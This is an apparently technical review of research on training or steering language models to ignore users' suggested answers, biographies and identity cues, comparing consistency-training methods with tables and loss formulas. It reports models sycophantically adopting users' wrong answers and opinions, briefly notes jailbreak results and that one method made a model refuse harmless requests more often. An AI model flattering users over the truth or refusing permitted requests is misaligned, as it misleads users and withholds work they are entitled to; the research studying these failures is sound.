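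Blanking a model's profile of the user is harder than setting it to a particular group. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that three small open models inferred users' identities from stereotyped hobbies and foods, sometimes even against what the users had said about themselves. Steering the models towards the stated identity corrected this. When users had not stated an identity, the researchers steered towards "no information", but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering questions that hinted at the user's background. This may be because adding a vector leaves the original signal in place, whereas Karvonen and Marks overwrote it with a fixed value.

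Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, removed a signal instead of adding one. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in hints about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and then asked for five film recommendations. The average difference in activations within these pairs gave a unit direction v for each attribute, which they subtracted with strength α:

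h′ = h − α ⟨h, v⟩ v

In conversations with Qwen3-8B that hinted at both race and age, subtracting the race direction at strength α = 5 lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.128. Setting α = 1 deletes the component along that direction, but α = 5 multiplies it by −4, which pushes against the cue and can leave it fully readable with its sign reversed. Yan and colleagues did not test whether probes could still recover the attribute. MMLU accuracy fell by up to 2.8 points at α = 5 and changed by at most 0.6 points at α = 1.

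The edit was also imprecise. It significantly reduced the targeted content in seven of 18 combinations of model and attributes, but left content linked to the user's other attribute unchanged in only three of those seven. Karvonen and Marks didn't measure effects on attributes other than race and gender. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can worsen others.

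For reducing sycophancy, a model's profile of what users want may be more useful than its profile of who they are. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering a model along directions from probes for its assumptions about the user's intent reduced social sycophancy.

### Questions where identity should count

One test question in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) is about the user's recommended daily iron intake. This is around 8 mg for a man and above 15 mg for a woman who menstruates. It rises further in pregnancy and falls after menopause. A model that fixes gender at the midpoint has to give everyone the same reply. It could list every case or ask for details the user has already given, but any single figure would be wrong for many people. MMLU scores would hardly reflect this loss, because the benchmark's questions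 seldom depend on who is asking.

A company can switch on the edit for résumé screening and leave it off elsewhere. A general assistant may get a résumé and a medical question from the same person, so it would have to judge which attributes matter for each request. Prompts don't reliably produce this judgement. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) found that debiasing prompts generally made models worse at distinguishing between groups where they should. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that such failures come from a shortcut, treating all groups alike, and not from a lack of ability. If so, training a model to be invariant to identity in every context could strengthen the shortcut.

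Yan and colleagues point out the same risk in their film task. If the user seems to be a child, removing the age direction could remove suitable recommendations along with the stereotypes.

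## Training activations to match a prompt without the cue

Karvonen and Marks had to run their edit every time the model processed a résumé. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead changes the model's weights so that it computes nearly the same activations with a cue as without one. Irpan and colleagues introduced the method in October 2025 and tried it on four open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model from Google.

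### What perfect matching could achieve

In the patching experiment on Gemma 2 2B, fully patching the model raised its avoidance of the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. This gives an idea of how much ACT could help if it trained the model to match the activations perfectly.

Ordinary mistakes could explain nearly all of the remaining 14%. The test used MMLU questions, and Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of those wrong without any cue. If the user suggests one of the three wrong options at random, a model that ignored the user would still choose that option in a third of its wrong answers, or on 13% of all questions.

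The other possible cause is that the model rereads the cue while it writes, which it can do only if the patch leaves the cue's own activations in place. The paper's main text describes patching every position in the prompt, which would replace those activations. But a caption and Irpan and colleagues' post about the work describe patching only the final tokens that both prompts share, which would leave them in place.

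### The ACT loss term by term

ACT turns paired invariance into a training loss by penalising the squared distance between cued and clean activations:

L_ACT(θ) = average over ℓ and t of ‖ h_θ(x+c, ℓ, t) − sg[ h_θ₀(x, ℓ, t) ] ‖²

The first term is the model's activation on the cued prompt, with its current weights θ. The second is the activation that the original model, with weights θ₀, computed on the clean prompt. The squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between their components. Every layer ℓ and every matching token t counts equally in the average.

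The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which makes the training software treat the clean activation as a constant. Without it, training could also reduce the distance by making clean activations more like cued ones. The model might then lean towards nuclear power (A) even when the user hadn't suggested it.

Suppose an activation is a single number, 3 on the clean prompt and 5 on the cued one. The loss is the squared difference, 4, and training lowers the cued value until it reaches 3, where the gradient is zero. Gradient reversal has no such stopping point, which is why the encoder in the earlier example overshot.

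The loss doesn't include the current model's activations on the clean prompt. Suppose an activation starts at 5 on the cued prompt and 3 on the clean one, so the target is 3. If training lowers it by 2 on every prompt, the cued value reaches 3 and the loss is zero, but the clean value falls to 1. So even at zero loss, the trained model's activations may still differ between the cued and clean prompts, and its answers to clean questions may have changed. Adding clean prompts to the training data, with their original activations as targets, would fix this.

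*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) uses a version that recomputes the target, the clean activations, at every training step. If the current weights produce them, lowering every activation by 2 also lowers the target by 2 and leaves the difference between the prompts unchanged. The drawback is that nothing then keeps the clean activations close to their original values.

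The tokens t are only those in the ending that both prompts share. In the energy example, this ending is the question and its options, so the loss covers neither the cue nor the answer.

Irpan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, to save memory, so training could reduce the cue's effect only by changing what the attention heads read and copy. A head uses the same weights at every token, so if it learns to ignore the cue while the model processes the question, it may also ignore it while the model writes the answer, though the loss encourages this only indirectly.

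Irpan and colleagues multiplied the loss by 0.0001, because even small gradients from activations could change the model's behaviour a lot. The cue can still be readable from the activations when the loss is low. For example, if suggestion A raises one component by 0.1 and suggestion B lowers it by 0.1, the squared distance from the clean activation is only 0.01 in each case, but a linear probe could still read the suggestion perfectly if that component otherwise hardly varies. Irpan and colleagues measured distances and did not train probes for the cue.

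### Matching the answer instead

The main alternative is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, had introduced the year before. The model first answers the clean prompt. The trainer then adds a cue to the prompt and fine-tunes the model to give the same answer, y:

L_BCT(θ) = − sum over i of log P_θ(yᵢ | x+c, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), with y sampled from P_θ₀(· | x)

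Here yᵢ is the answer's i-th token. If the model answers "coal" to the clean energy question, training raises the probability of "coal" when the user has suggested nuclear power. BCT thus aims to make the output invariant, without constraining how the model represents the cue. Unlike ACT, it also trains on the answer's tokens, including any written reasoning.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its general behaviour. They picked the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct. They measured the biased reasoning rate, which is how often the model chooses a particular wrong option with the cue minus how often it chooses that option without it.

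This rate fell from 23% to 3% for suggested answers on types of question that were not in the training data. It fell to 16% in a control model trained on its own answers to clean prompts, so some of the improvement came from further fine-tuning rather than from the pairing with cues.

The training also made the model less likely to change a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" The rate fell from 50% to 17%, compared with 39% in the control. This is better transfer than the patching experiments would suggest, since expressions of doubt and suggested answers rely on partly different attention heads. Across all eight kinds of cue absent from training, the average rate fell by 37%, from 43% to 27%. The reduction was only 20% when training used a single version of the suggestion instead of dozens of paraphrases.

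### Results on five models

Irpan and colleagues trained models on science and reasoning questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU. For each method they tried several learning rates and kept the run with the best combined score for avoiding sycophancy and answering correctly. The table gives the percentage of cued questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer, and its accuracy on MMLU without cues.

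| Model | Avoids user's answer: before | ACT | BCT | Accuracy: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

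Each figure has a margin of error of about one point. ACT worked best on Gemma 3 27B, raising resistance by 12.3 points and accuracy by 1.9 points. It worked worst on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where resistance rose by 0.7 points, within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points, well outside it.

Before training, Gemini was more resistant than the other models, avoiding the suggested answer 86% of the time. By the same reasoning as for Gemma 2 2B, a model with Gemini's accuracy that ignored the user's suggestion would avoid that answer about 97% of the time. ACT closed less than a tenth of this gap, and BCT closed about 30% of it. On the four Gemma models, ACT closed between 40% and 55% of the corresponding gap.

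Patching had closed nearly all of that gap on Gemma 2 2B, so matching activations perfectly would help a good deal. ACT did not achieve a perfect match, and the model scored 64% after training, about the same as the 65% with a patch at layer 20 alone.

The higher accuracy on Gemma 3 27B is surprising because ACT never trains on answers. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to focus on relevant facts or become better prepared for multiple-choice questions. Neither idea explains why Gemini and Gemma 2 2B lost accuracy. One untested possibility is the flaw in the loss described above, which lets activations on clean prompts drift.

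Fresh training data did better in the other comparisons. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4%. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards its answer to the clean prompt and away from its answer to the cued one. This raised avoidance to 72.0% on Gemma 2 2B, the best result of any method on that model, but lowered it to 73.0% on Gemini.

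ACT was much weaker than BCT against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On one benchmark, BCT cut the jailbreak success rate against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. However, BCT also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

All these sycophancy tests use wrong suggestions. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) later tested correct suggestions and cues in other positions, and found that correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

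### The same gain with different activations

On Gemma 3 4B, ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy almost equally, so Irpan and colleagues checked whether they changed the model in the same way. The distance between cued and clean activations rose during BCT, and the loss that BCT minimises barely fell during ACT. A model can therefore become less sycophantic without its activations moving towards the ACT target.

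This is weaker evidence about paired invariance. The ACT loss measures distance from the original model's clean activations, and almost any fine-tuning moves a model away from those. If the plotted distance is this loss, it could rise even while the trained model's own cued and clean activations moved closer together. Comparing those two sets of activations directly would show whether they did.

Irpan and colleagues recommend BCT for practical use because it needs no access to activations. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have since improved on it by training on the answers a model gives to cued prompts. A frozen copy of the model, which receives only the clean prompt, scores each token of such an answer. The penalty at token i is:

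log P_θ(yᵢ | x+c, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log P_θ₀(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The penalty is large where the cue makes a token much more likely than it would be on the clean prompt. Across three models that reason before answering, this method reduced the rate of adopting the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. Both methods train the reasoning itself, where Duszenko and colleagues found that much of the shift takes place, while ACT trains activations only up to the end of the prompt.

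### Matching attention patterns or feed-forward units

In 2026, Gautam, Shah and colleagues introduced two variants of ACT that match other parts of the model on the same shared tokens. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares where each attention head looks. Let a be the weights that head k assigns to earlier tokens:

L_AttCT = average over ℓ, k and t of JSD( a(x+c, ℓ, k, t), a(x, ℓ, k, t) )

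JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average r:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ r) + ½ KL(q ‖ r), where r = (p + q) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that has nonzero probability under the first. The average r gives nonzero probability to every outcome that either distribution does, so JSD is always finite.

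MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the hidden units inside each feed-forward layer, just after the layer's nonlinear step. With m for the vector of these units:

L_MLPCT = average over ℓ and t of 1 − cos( m(x+c, ℓ, t), m(x, ℓ, t) )

Neither loss requires the full activations to match. Two heads can attend to the same tokens but copy different information from them, and cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length. MLPCT freezes the feed-forward weights, so training has to change the model's attention until those layers produce similar outputs with and without the cue.

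For MLPCT on Gemma 3 4B, cosine distance reduced the biased reasoning rate by 87%, while squared error between vectors scaled to length 1 reduced it by only 33%. These two losses differ only by a constant factor, because the squared distance between vectors of length 1 is exactly 2(1 − cos). Gautam and colleagues attribute the poor result to discarding magnitude, but cosine distance discards it too. The more likely cause is that the loss becomes small when training averages it over thousands of units.

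They trained five models on 4,000 prompts with suggested answers, using small adapters added to the frozen weights. The table gives the biased reasoning rate on MMLU in percent.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | 41.3 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 24.2 | −0.2 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
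| Qwen3-8B | 19.8 | 24.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

All three methods that match internal states nearly eliminated the effect of a wrong suggestion, while BCT did little to reduce it. In the earlier results on Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, BCT did as well as ACT, which closed only about two-fifths of the gap. The training set-ups differed, and Irpan and colleagues had chosen a separate learning rate for each method. BCT's weak result here may reflect too little training or poor tuning, so the table is not good evidence that matching internal states works better.

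Accuracy on MMLU without cues changed by at most 1.6 points for ACT, AttCT and MLPCT. In a further test on maths, common-sense and factual questions, Gemma 3 4B scored 39.9% before training and after each of eight training runs, and Gemma 3 27B scored 58.9% every time. Changing a model's weights should alter at least a few answers out of hundreds, so this second evaluation may have been run without the trained adapters.

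Evidence on which layers to match is mixed. AttCT worked at least as well when the loss covered only the last quarter of the layers, while MLPCT worked better when it covered all layers. A loss on late layers can still change earlier ones, because gradients flow backwards through the network. Irpan and colleagues ran a stricter test on Gemma 2 2B by updating only the weights in the second half of the layers. Even though the user's opinion enters the network before those layers, this gave about three-quarters of ACT's gain in resistance, with slightly higher accuracy.

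Gautam and colleagues found no clear benefit from combining methods. Alternating between two losses, or training on one and then the other, rarely beat the better of the two methods alone.

### One correction or several

Gautam and colleagues then tested whether the methods teach the model the same correction. For each trained version of Gemma 3 4B, they subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's on the same prompts and averaged the differences to get a direction. The directions for ACT, AttCT and MLPCT were similar, with average cosines of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the feed-forward output at layer 13. Training with one of these methods also reduced the losses of the other two. Adding one method's direction to the original model caused changes later in the network that resembled those from the other methods, while adding random vectors of the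 same length did not.

We should expect some agreement between the learned directions, because all three methods try to match the same clean run. If each method succeeded perfectly on cued prompts, it would shift the activations by exactly the difference between the original model's clean and cued activations. Comparing the learned directions with that difference would show whether they have anything else in common.

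BCT's direction was unrelated to the others at layer 13 and partly opposed to them at layer 28, with cosines of −0.22 to −0.45. Gautam and colleagues conclude that BCT leads to a different solution, but in their results BCT did not reduce the effect of suggestions on Gemma 3 4B. If the direction was measured on that same trained model, it can't represent a successful correction, and the comparison shows little about how BCT works when it succeeds.

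They also report that the residual stream carries the correction for all four methods. They added a method's direction at one layer, measured the resulting change later in the residual stream, and subtracted it. This removed almost all of the effect on the answer. The architecture nearly guarantees this result, since later layers receive the output of earlier ones only through the residual stream.

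In a more informative patching test, copying one residual activation from the ACT model into the original model at layer 26 corrected 78% of the answers where the original model had repeated the user's error and the ACT model was right. Patches from early layers had little effect. The answer may already be largely determined by layer 26, so the test is better at showing where the result of the correction appears than where the correction starts.

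### Biographies and opinions

The largest failure came on sycophancy tests that Anthropic published in 2022. In each, a user gives a short biography that states or implies certain views, then asks a question about politics, philosophy or language research. The score is how often the model picks the answer that matches the user's views, and 50% would mean no sycophancy.

The five models averaged about 90% before training and still averaged about 79% to 84% after training on suggested answers, depending on the method. ACT lowered the rate for every model, but only to between 74% and 88%. Gautam and colleagues list the benchmark among those on which none of their methods worked well.

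In an apparent exception, Gemma 3 27B agreed with the user only 46% of the time after BCT, down from 92%. This score alone doesn't show that the model had learned to resist biographies, because a model that always picked the same letter would also score close to 50% if the answers that fit the biographies were evenly split between the letters. Wrong suggestions on MMLU also still affected Gemma almost as much as before.

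Scores differ widely across the benchmark's three parts. In a separate experiment, the untrained Gemma 3 27B gave the fitting answer on 76% of the political questions and 91% of all questions, which implies about 98% on philosophy and language research if the three parts are equally large. Ordinary instruction tuning raised the political figure to 87%, so changes of around ten points can occur without any consistency objective.

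The failure shows that resistance to suggested answers transfers poorly to biographies. Activation matching might still work on biographies, because the training prompts all differed from them in naming an answer. Fu and colleagues' results on identity and stated opinions also suggest that the two cues need separate training data.

An experimenter could create that data by deleting the biography and matching activations on the question that follows. It is harder to decide whether the prompt without the biography is the right target. The model's answer to that prompt is usually its best guess at the truth if the question is factual, but if the question is political, the answer is whatever view the model expresses by default, and training would teach the model to express that view to everyone.

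## Four consistency methods compared on correct and incorrect cues

The suggestions in the MMLU tests that researchers used for BCT, ACT and AttCT are always wrong, so a model that ignored every suggestion would do perfectly. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues trained models with all three methods on the same prompts and tested them with both correct and incorrect suggestions. They added a fourth method, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which uses reinforcement learning to make a model give the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it.

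### One training set for four methods

The assistant versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks with a single letter and no written reasoning. Each of the 1,213 training prompts put a suggested answer, such as "I believe the answer is B", before the question. The suggestion was right in 239 prompts, or 20%, which is no better than guessing. Every method trained small adapters added to the frozen model, with three random seeds.

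The test questions were new, and each came with either the trained cue or one of five cue types not used in training. The planted earlier answer, the irrelevant fact and the mislabelled worked example had appeared in the researchers' study of the cue circuit. The other two were an argument for a wrong option and a square that marks the labelled answer in each worked example but a wrong option in the test question.

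Harmful cue following is the share of questions answered correctly without a cue on which the model switches to the wrong option that the cue names. Helpful cue following is the share of questions answered wrongly without a cue on which the model gives the right answer when the cue names it. The researchers called a method selective if it lowered harmful following by at least 5 percentage points and lowered helpful following by at most half as much.

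The researchers wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored were correct. Many of the failures missed a numerical threshold, sometimes by less than the margin of error. Two broad predictions held: every method reduced helpful following, and the known cue circuit still carried the remaining errors in Llama. Writing the predictions in advance protects only partly against hindsight, because the researchers wrote the later ones after seeing earlier results.

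### Resistance to wrong suggestions

The table gives harmful cue following in percent.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

All four methods reduced the effect of the trained cue, and all transferred less well to other cues. BCT left Llama's average unchanged because it helped with some cues and hurt with others. After BCT, planted earlier answers swayed Llama less often (58.0% of the time, down from 75.1%), but arguments for a wrong option swayed it more often (74.3%, up from 50.9%).

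RMCT's lead on Gemma is partly misleading because the trained model answered D to 54% of questions without any cue. Matching how often a model gives the suggested letter with and without the suggestion doesn't rule out such a preference, since the two rates are also equal for a model that always answers D. At ten times the chosen learning rate, Gemma gave the same letter on at least 95% of validation questions. Adjusting for letter preferences nearly eliminated RMCT's advantage over BCT on the other cues in Gemma, but the advantage remained large in Llama.

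The ranking of the methods is less certain than the results they share. Each method kept its original settings, so the methods also differ in which weights they train and how many updates they make. RMCT samples 256 answers per question. In this comparison, most of BCT's training loss comes from predicting the text of the question, because the loss covers the prompt as well as the one-letter answer.

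The learning rate also matters a great deal. BCT barely reduced the influence of suggestions in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), and Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the learning rate was too low. On the same evaluation, Gemma 2 2B's biased reasoning rate was 54% before BCT and remained 54% after BCT with a learning rate of 0.00001. With a learning rate of 0.0001, it fell to 14.5%, but accuracy without cues also fell, from 59.6% to 51.2%. The published settings for Gemma 3 4B used a learning rate of 0.000001.

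### Correct suggestions lose as much influence

Averaged over six wordings and four positions in the prompt, ACT lowered harmful following in Gemma by 25.2 points and helpful following by 30.9. Helpful following fell 1.10 to 1.32 times as much as harmful following for the four methods on Gemma, and 1.24 to 1.36 times as much for ACT, AttCT and RMCT on Llama. The ratio for BCT on Llama was 3.55, but only because BCT hardly reduced harmful following.

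These ratios compare results on different questions, because harmful following is measured on questions the model answers correctly without a cue and helpful following on those it answers incorrectly. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested correct and incorrect suggestions on the same questions, using only those the model answered incorrectly without a cue both before and after training. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion came before the options.

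| Model and training | Correct suggestion, before to after | Wrong suggestion, before to after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62 to 6 | 57 to 5 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 to 9 | 58 to 4 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66 to 12 | 59 to 8 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61 to 11 | 56 to 4 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 to 24 | 57 to 17 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 to 18 | 57 to 15 |
| Llama, AttCT | 66 to 21 | 56 to 17 |
| Llama, RMCT | 58 to 5 | 56 to 5 |

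The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the pattern is the same in all eight rows. It follows from the objectives, which share one form:

L = average over x and c of d( f(x+c), f(x) )

Here f is whatever the method matches (the answer, the activations, the attention patterns or the rate of giving the suggested letter), and d measures the difference. The formula does not include the correct answer. The loss is lowest when f(x+c) equals f(x) for every cue, right or wrong, so a model minimises it by ignoring the cue.

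BCT therefore often trained the models to keep a wrong answer when the user had suggested the right one. Of the 239 training questions with a correct suggestion, BCT's target answer was wrong on 144 for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

Before training, the models followed correct suggestions only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones on these questions, so no method destroyed a working ability to tell them apart. Training instead removed the models' tendency to follow suggestions when they couldn't answer correctly on their own. That does no harm on the training data, where suggestions were right 20% of the time, but the models would get many more questions wrong with users who are right 70% of the time.

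*Many Biases, One Circuit* shows how indiscriminate a model's original habit of following cues can be. Gupta and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a cue that began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option. The model picked that option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without the cue. They also multiplied the model's attention to the cue by 0.1 in every layer. Reducing attention to a sentence weakens its influence whether or not it is true. For an ordinary suggestion, the change removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions had added and 76% of the accuracy that correct ones had added. In a smaller test on Llama, the figures were 85% and 60%.

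Methods that need no training have a similar drawback. Shapira and colleagues compared open models with and without anti-sycophancy prompts and activation steering, and found that sycophancy and useful updating tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.90.

### Cues after the answer options

In training, the suggestion always came before the question. Gupta and colleagues tested whether its position mattered by moving it to three other places: just before the options, just after them, and at the end of the prompt, after the instruction to answer with a letter. The table gives the percentage of harmful following that each method removed.

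| Model and training | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
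| Llama, RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

ACT and AttCT removed more than nine-tenths of harmful following when the cue was in the trained position, but less than a tenth when it was at the end of the prompt. This difference explains why ACT only about halved the effect of the trained cue in the first set of results, where two-thirds of the test prompts put the cue somewhere other than the trained position. BCT made Llama more susceptible to suggestions late in the prompt than it was before training.

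The untrained models are most vulnerable to late suggestions. Before ACT, Gemma followed 88% of wrong suggestions at the end of the prompt and 49% of those before the question. After ACT, it still followed about 80% of the late ones. Among combinations of wording and position with similar initial effects, ACT on Llama removed 82% of harmful following when the suggestion came before the options and 17% when it came after them, so the strength of late suggestions doesn't explain ACT's poor results on them. Wording mattered little, since new phrasings placed before the options lost about as much influence as phrasings from the training data.

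RMCT held up best on Llama. Its apparent success on Gemma comes mostly from the model's preference for D, because a model that always answers D appears to resist any cue suggesting another letter. A stricter count treats every wrong answer as following the cue and excludes questions whose correct answer is the model's preferred letter. By that count, RMCT removed only 18% of harmful following when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

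The position effect is probably due in part to which tokens the losses cover. When the suggestion comes first, ACT's loss averages over every token of the question, so the position where the answer begins contributes very little to the average. A suggestion at the end can influence the answer only through the last few tokens.

A variant of BCT supports this explanation. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma with the loss on the answer alone, still placing every suggestion before the question. This removed 85% of harmful following when the suggestion came at the end of the prompt. They also used a learning rate ten times higher and no ordinary instruction data, so the change in the loss may not account for the whole result.

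### The circuit after training

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether training had disabled the attention heads that carry cues to the answer. On prompts where a cue still caused an error, they replaced the outputs of seven of these heads in Gemma and three in Llama with the same heads' outputs on the clean prompts.

This corrected 84% to 91% of the remaining errors in Gemma and 60% to 81% in Llama, depending on the training method. Before training, it had corrected 82% in Gemma and 65% in Llama. Using random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. So after training, the circuit can still pass on a cue that reaches it.

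Most of the remaining errors came from cue types absent from training, so the patching result is mainly evidence that other cues still act through the circuit. For the trained cue alone, patching corrected 72% to 97% of errors, but the samples were small, and RMCT on Llama had only five errors left. The test also did not directly examine prompts on which training succeeded.

A layer-swap test does cover those prompts. The researchers copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time, and measured how much of the improvement each hybrid reproduced. All the questions were ones where the original model always followed the cue. If the trained model followed it on 20% of them and a hybrid on 40%, the hybrid would reproduce 60 points of the 80-point improvement, or 75%.

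| Layers copied (Gemma; Llama) | Gemma, ACT | Gemma, BCT | Llama, ACT | Llama, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–6; 0–8) | 49% | 49% | 73% | 71% |
| Just before the circuit (7–12; 9–14) | 51% | 71% | 70% | 72% |
| Circuit (13–18; 15–18) | 38% | 29% | 11% | 28% |
| After the circuit (19–25; 19–31) | 2% | 3% | 8% | 25% |

The shares can add up to more than 100%, because either of two changes may be enough on its own to restore the right answer. AttCT gave results similar to ACT's. The test can't locate RMCT's effect, since RMCT also changes feed-forward and output weights.

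ACT therefore works mainly by changing what reaches the circuit. In Llama, the first nine layers alone reproduce nearly three-quarters of the improvement, although Chen and colleagues found that the user's opinion reached the last token only at around layer 12. This suggests that ACT changes how the question's tokens incorporate the suggestion, which would also explain why it fails when the suggestion follows the question.

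Attention within the circuit gives weaker support. Gemma's reader heads attended about 20% less to the suggestion on prompts that ACT or AttCT had corrected, but at most 2% less on prompts where the suggestion still worked. Across all the relevant prompts, attention fell by 11% to 14%, well short of the 30% the researchers had predicted.

### Attempts to make BCT selective

If BCT is unselective because its targets ignore whether the cue is right, better targets might help. Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds.

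**Bayes-BCT** treats the suggestion as evidence from a user who is right with probability r. It samples the target from:

P(target = a) ∝ p₀(a | x) × L(c | a)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for option a on the clean prompt. With K options, L is r if the user suggested a and (1 − r)/(K − 1) if not. In the energy question, which has two options, setting r = 0.8 makes the target the user's suggestion 80% of the time if the model is undecided. If the model gives coal a probability of 90% and the user suggests nuclear power, the target is nuclear power 31% of the time. A model that learned this would defer to the user when unsure and mostly keep its own answer when confident.

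**Gold-gated BCT** uses the answer key to choose each training target. It keeps the model's own answer if that is right, and uses the user's suggestion if only the suggestion is right. It discards examples where neither is right.

The table gives the results on Gemma, with drops in percentage points. It includes BCT with varied cue positions, BCT with the loss on the answer alone, and a self-training control fine-tuned on the same answers and instruction data without cues.

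| Training | Drop in harmful following | Drop in helpful following | Helpful / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 30.4 | 38.4 | 1.26 |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 19.1 | 27.6 | 1.45 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 22.9 | 24.3 | 1.06 |
| BCT, four cue positions | 53.4 | 66.8 | 1.25 |
| BCT, loss on the answer only | 56.5 | 65.2 | 1.15 |
| Self-training control | 16.2 | 16.9 | 1.05 |

None came near 0.5, the ratio that would count as selective. Both sets of new targets mostly weakened the training, and neither clearly reduced harmful following on Llama.

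Bayes-BCT's targets assumed that users were right 80% of the time, but users' suggestions were right in only 20% of the training prompts, so the method often taught the model to adopt a wrong answer.

Gold-gated BCT had few examples that could teach selectivity. On Gemma, it kept roughly 690 examples, of which only 144 rewarded switching from a wrong answer to a correct suggestion. The wording didn't distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones, so the model could tell them apart only by using what it already knew. It seems to have done so slightly, since it still followed 21% of correct suggestions and 11% of wrong ones in the same-question test.

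Objectives that reward models for using cues well may do better. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time preserved performance when the cue was correct. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) reports that preference training can teach a model to weigh a source's stated reliability.

Varying the position of the cue solved the position problem on Gemma, where BCT then removed 93% of harmful following when the cue was at the end of the prompt, up from 18%. On Llama, BCT removed 55% when the cue was at the end, but the share it removed for suggestions before the question fell from 72% to 38%.

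On Gemma, the self-training control achieved two-thirds of BCT's reduction in how often the model followed the trained cue. Much of that reduction therefore comes from fine-tuning the model on its own answers, not from pairing them with cues. On Llama, the control made the model follow cues more often.

### Ordinary fine-tuning afterwards

Developers often fine-tune a model again after safety training. Gupta and colleagues simulated this with 125 steps on ordinary instruction data and measured how much of the improvement disappeared:

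relapse = (after fine-tuning − after consistency training) / (original − after consistency training)

ACT lowered Llama's harmful following of the trained cue from 55.5% to 23.6%. Fine-tuning then raised it to 43.4%, reversing 62% of the reduction. This relapse ranged from 29% to 67% across methods on Llama and from 19% to 45% on Gemma.

But the same fine-tuning also made the original models easier to sway, raising harmful following from 49.0% to 58.9% in Gemma and from 55.5% to 69.9% in Llama. After the researchers subtracted this general increase, no method showed a clear relapse on the trained cue. Results were worse on cue types absent from training. In Gemma, fine-tuning cancelled all of the improvement from ACT and AttCT on those cues, and the general increase accounted for only part of the loss.

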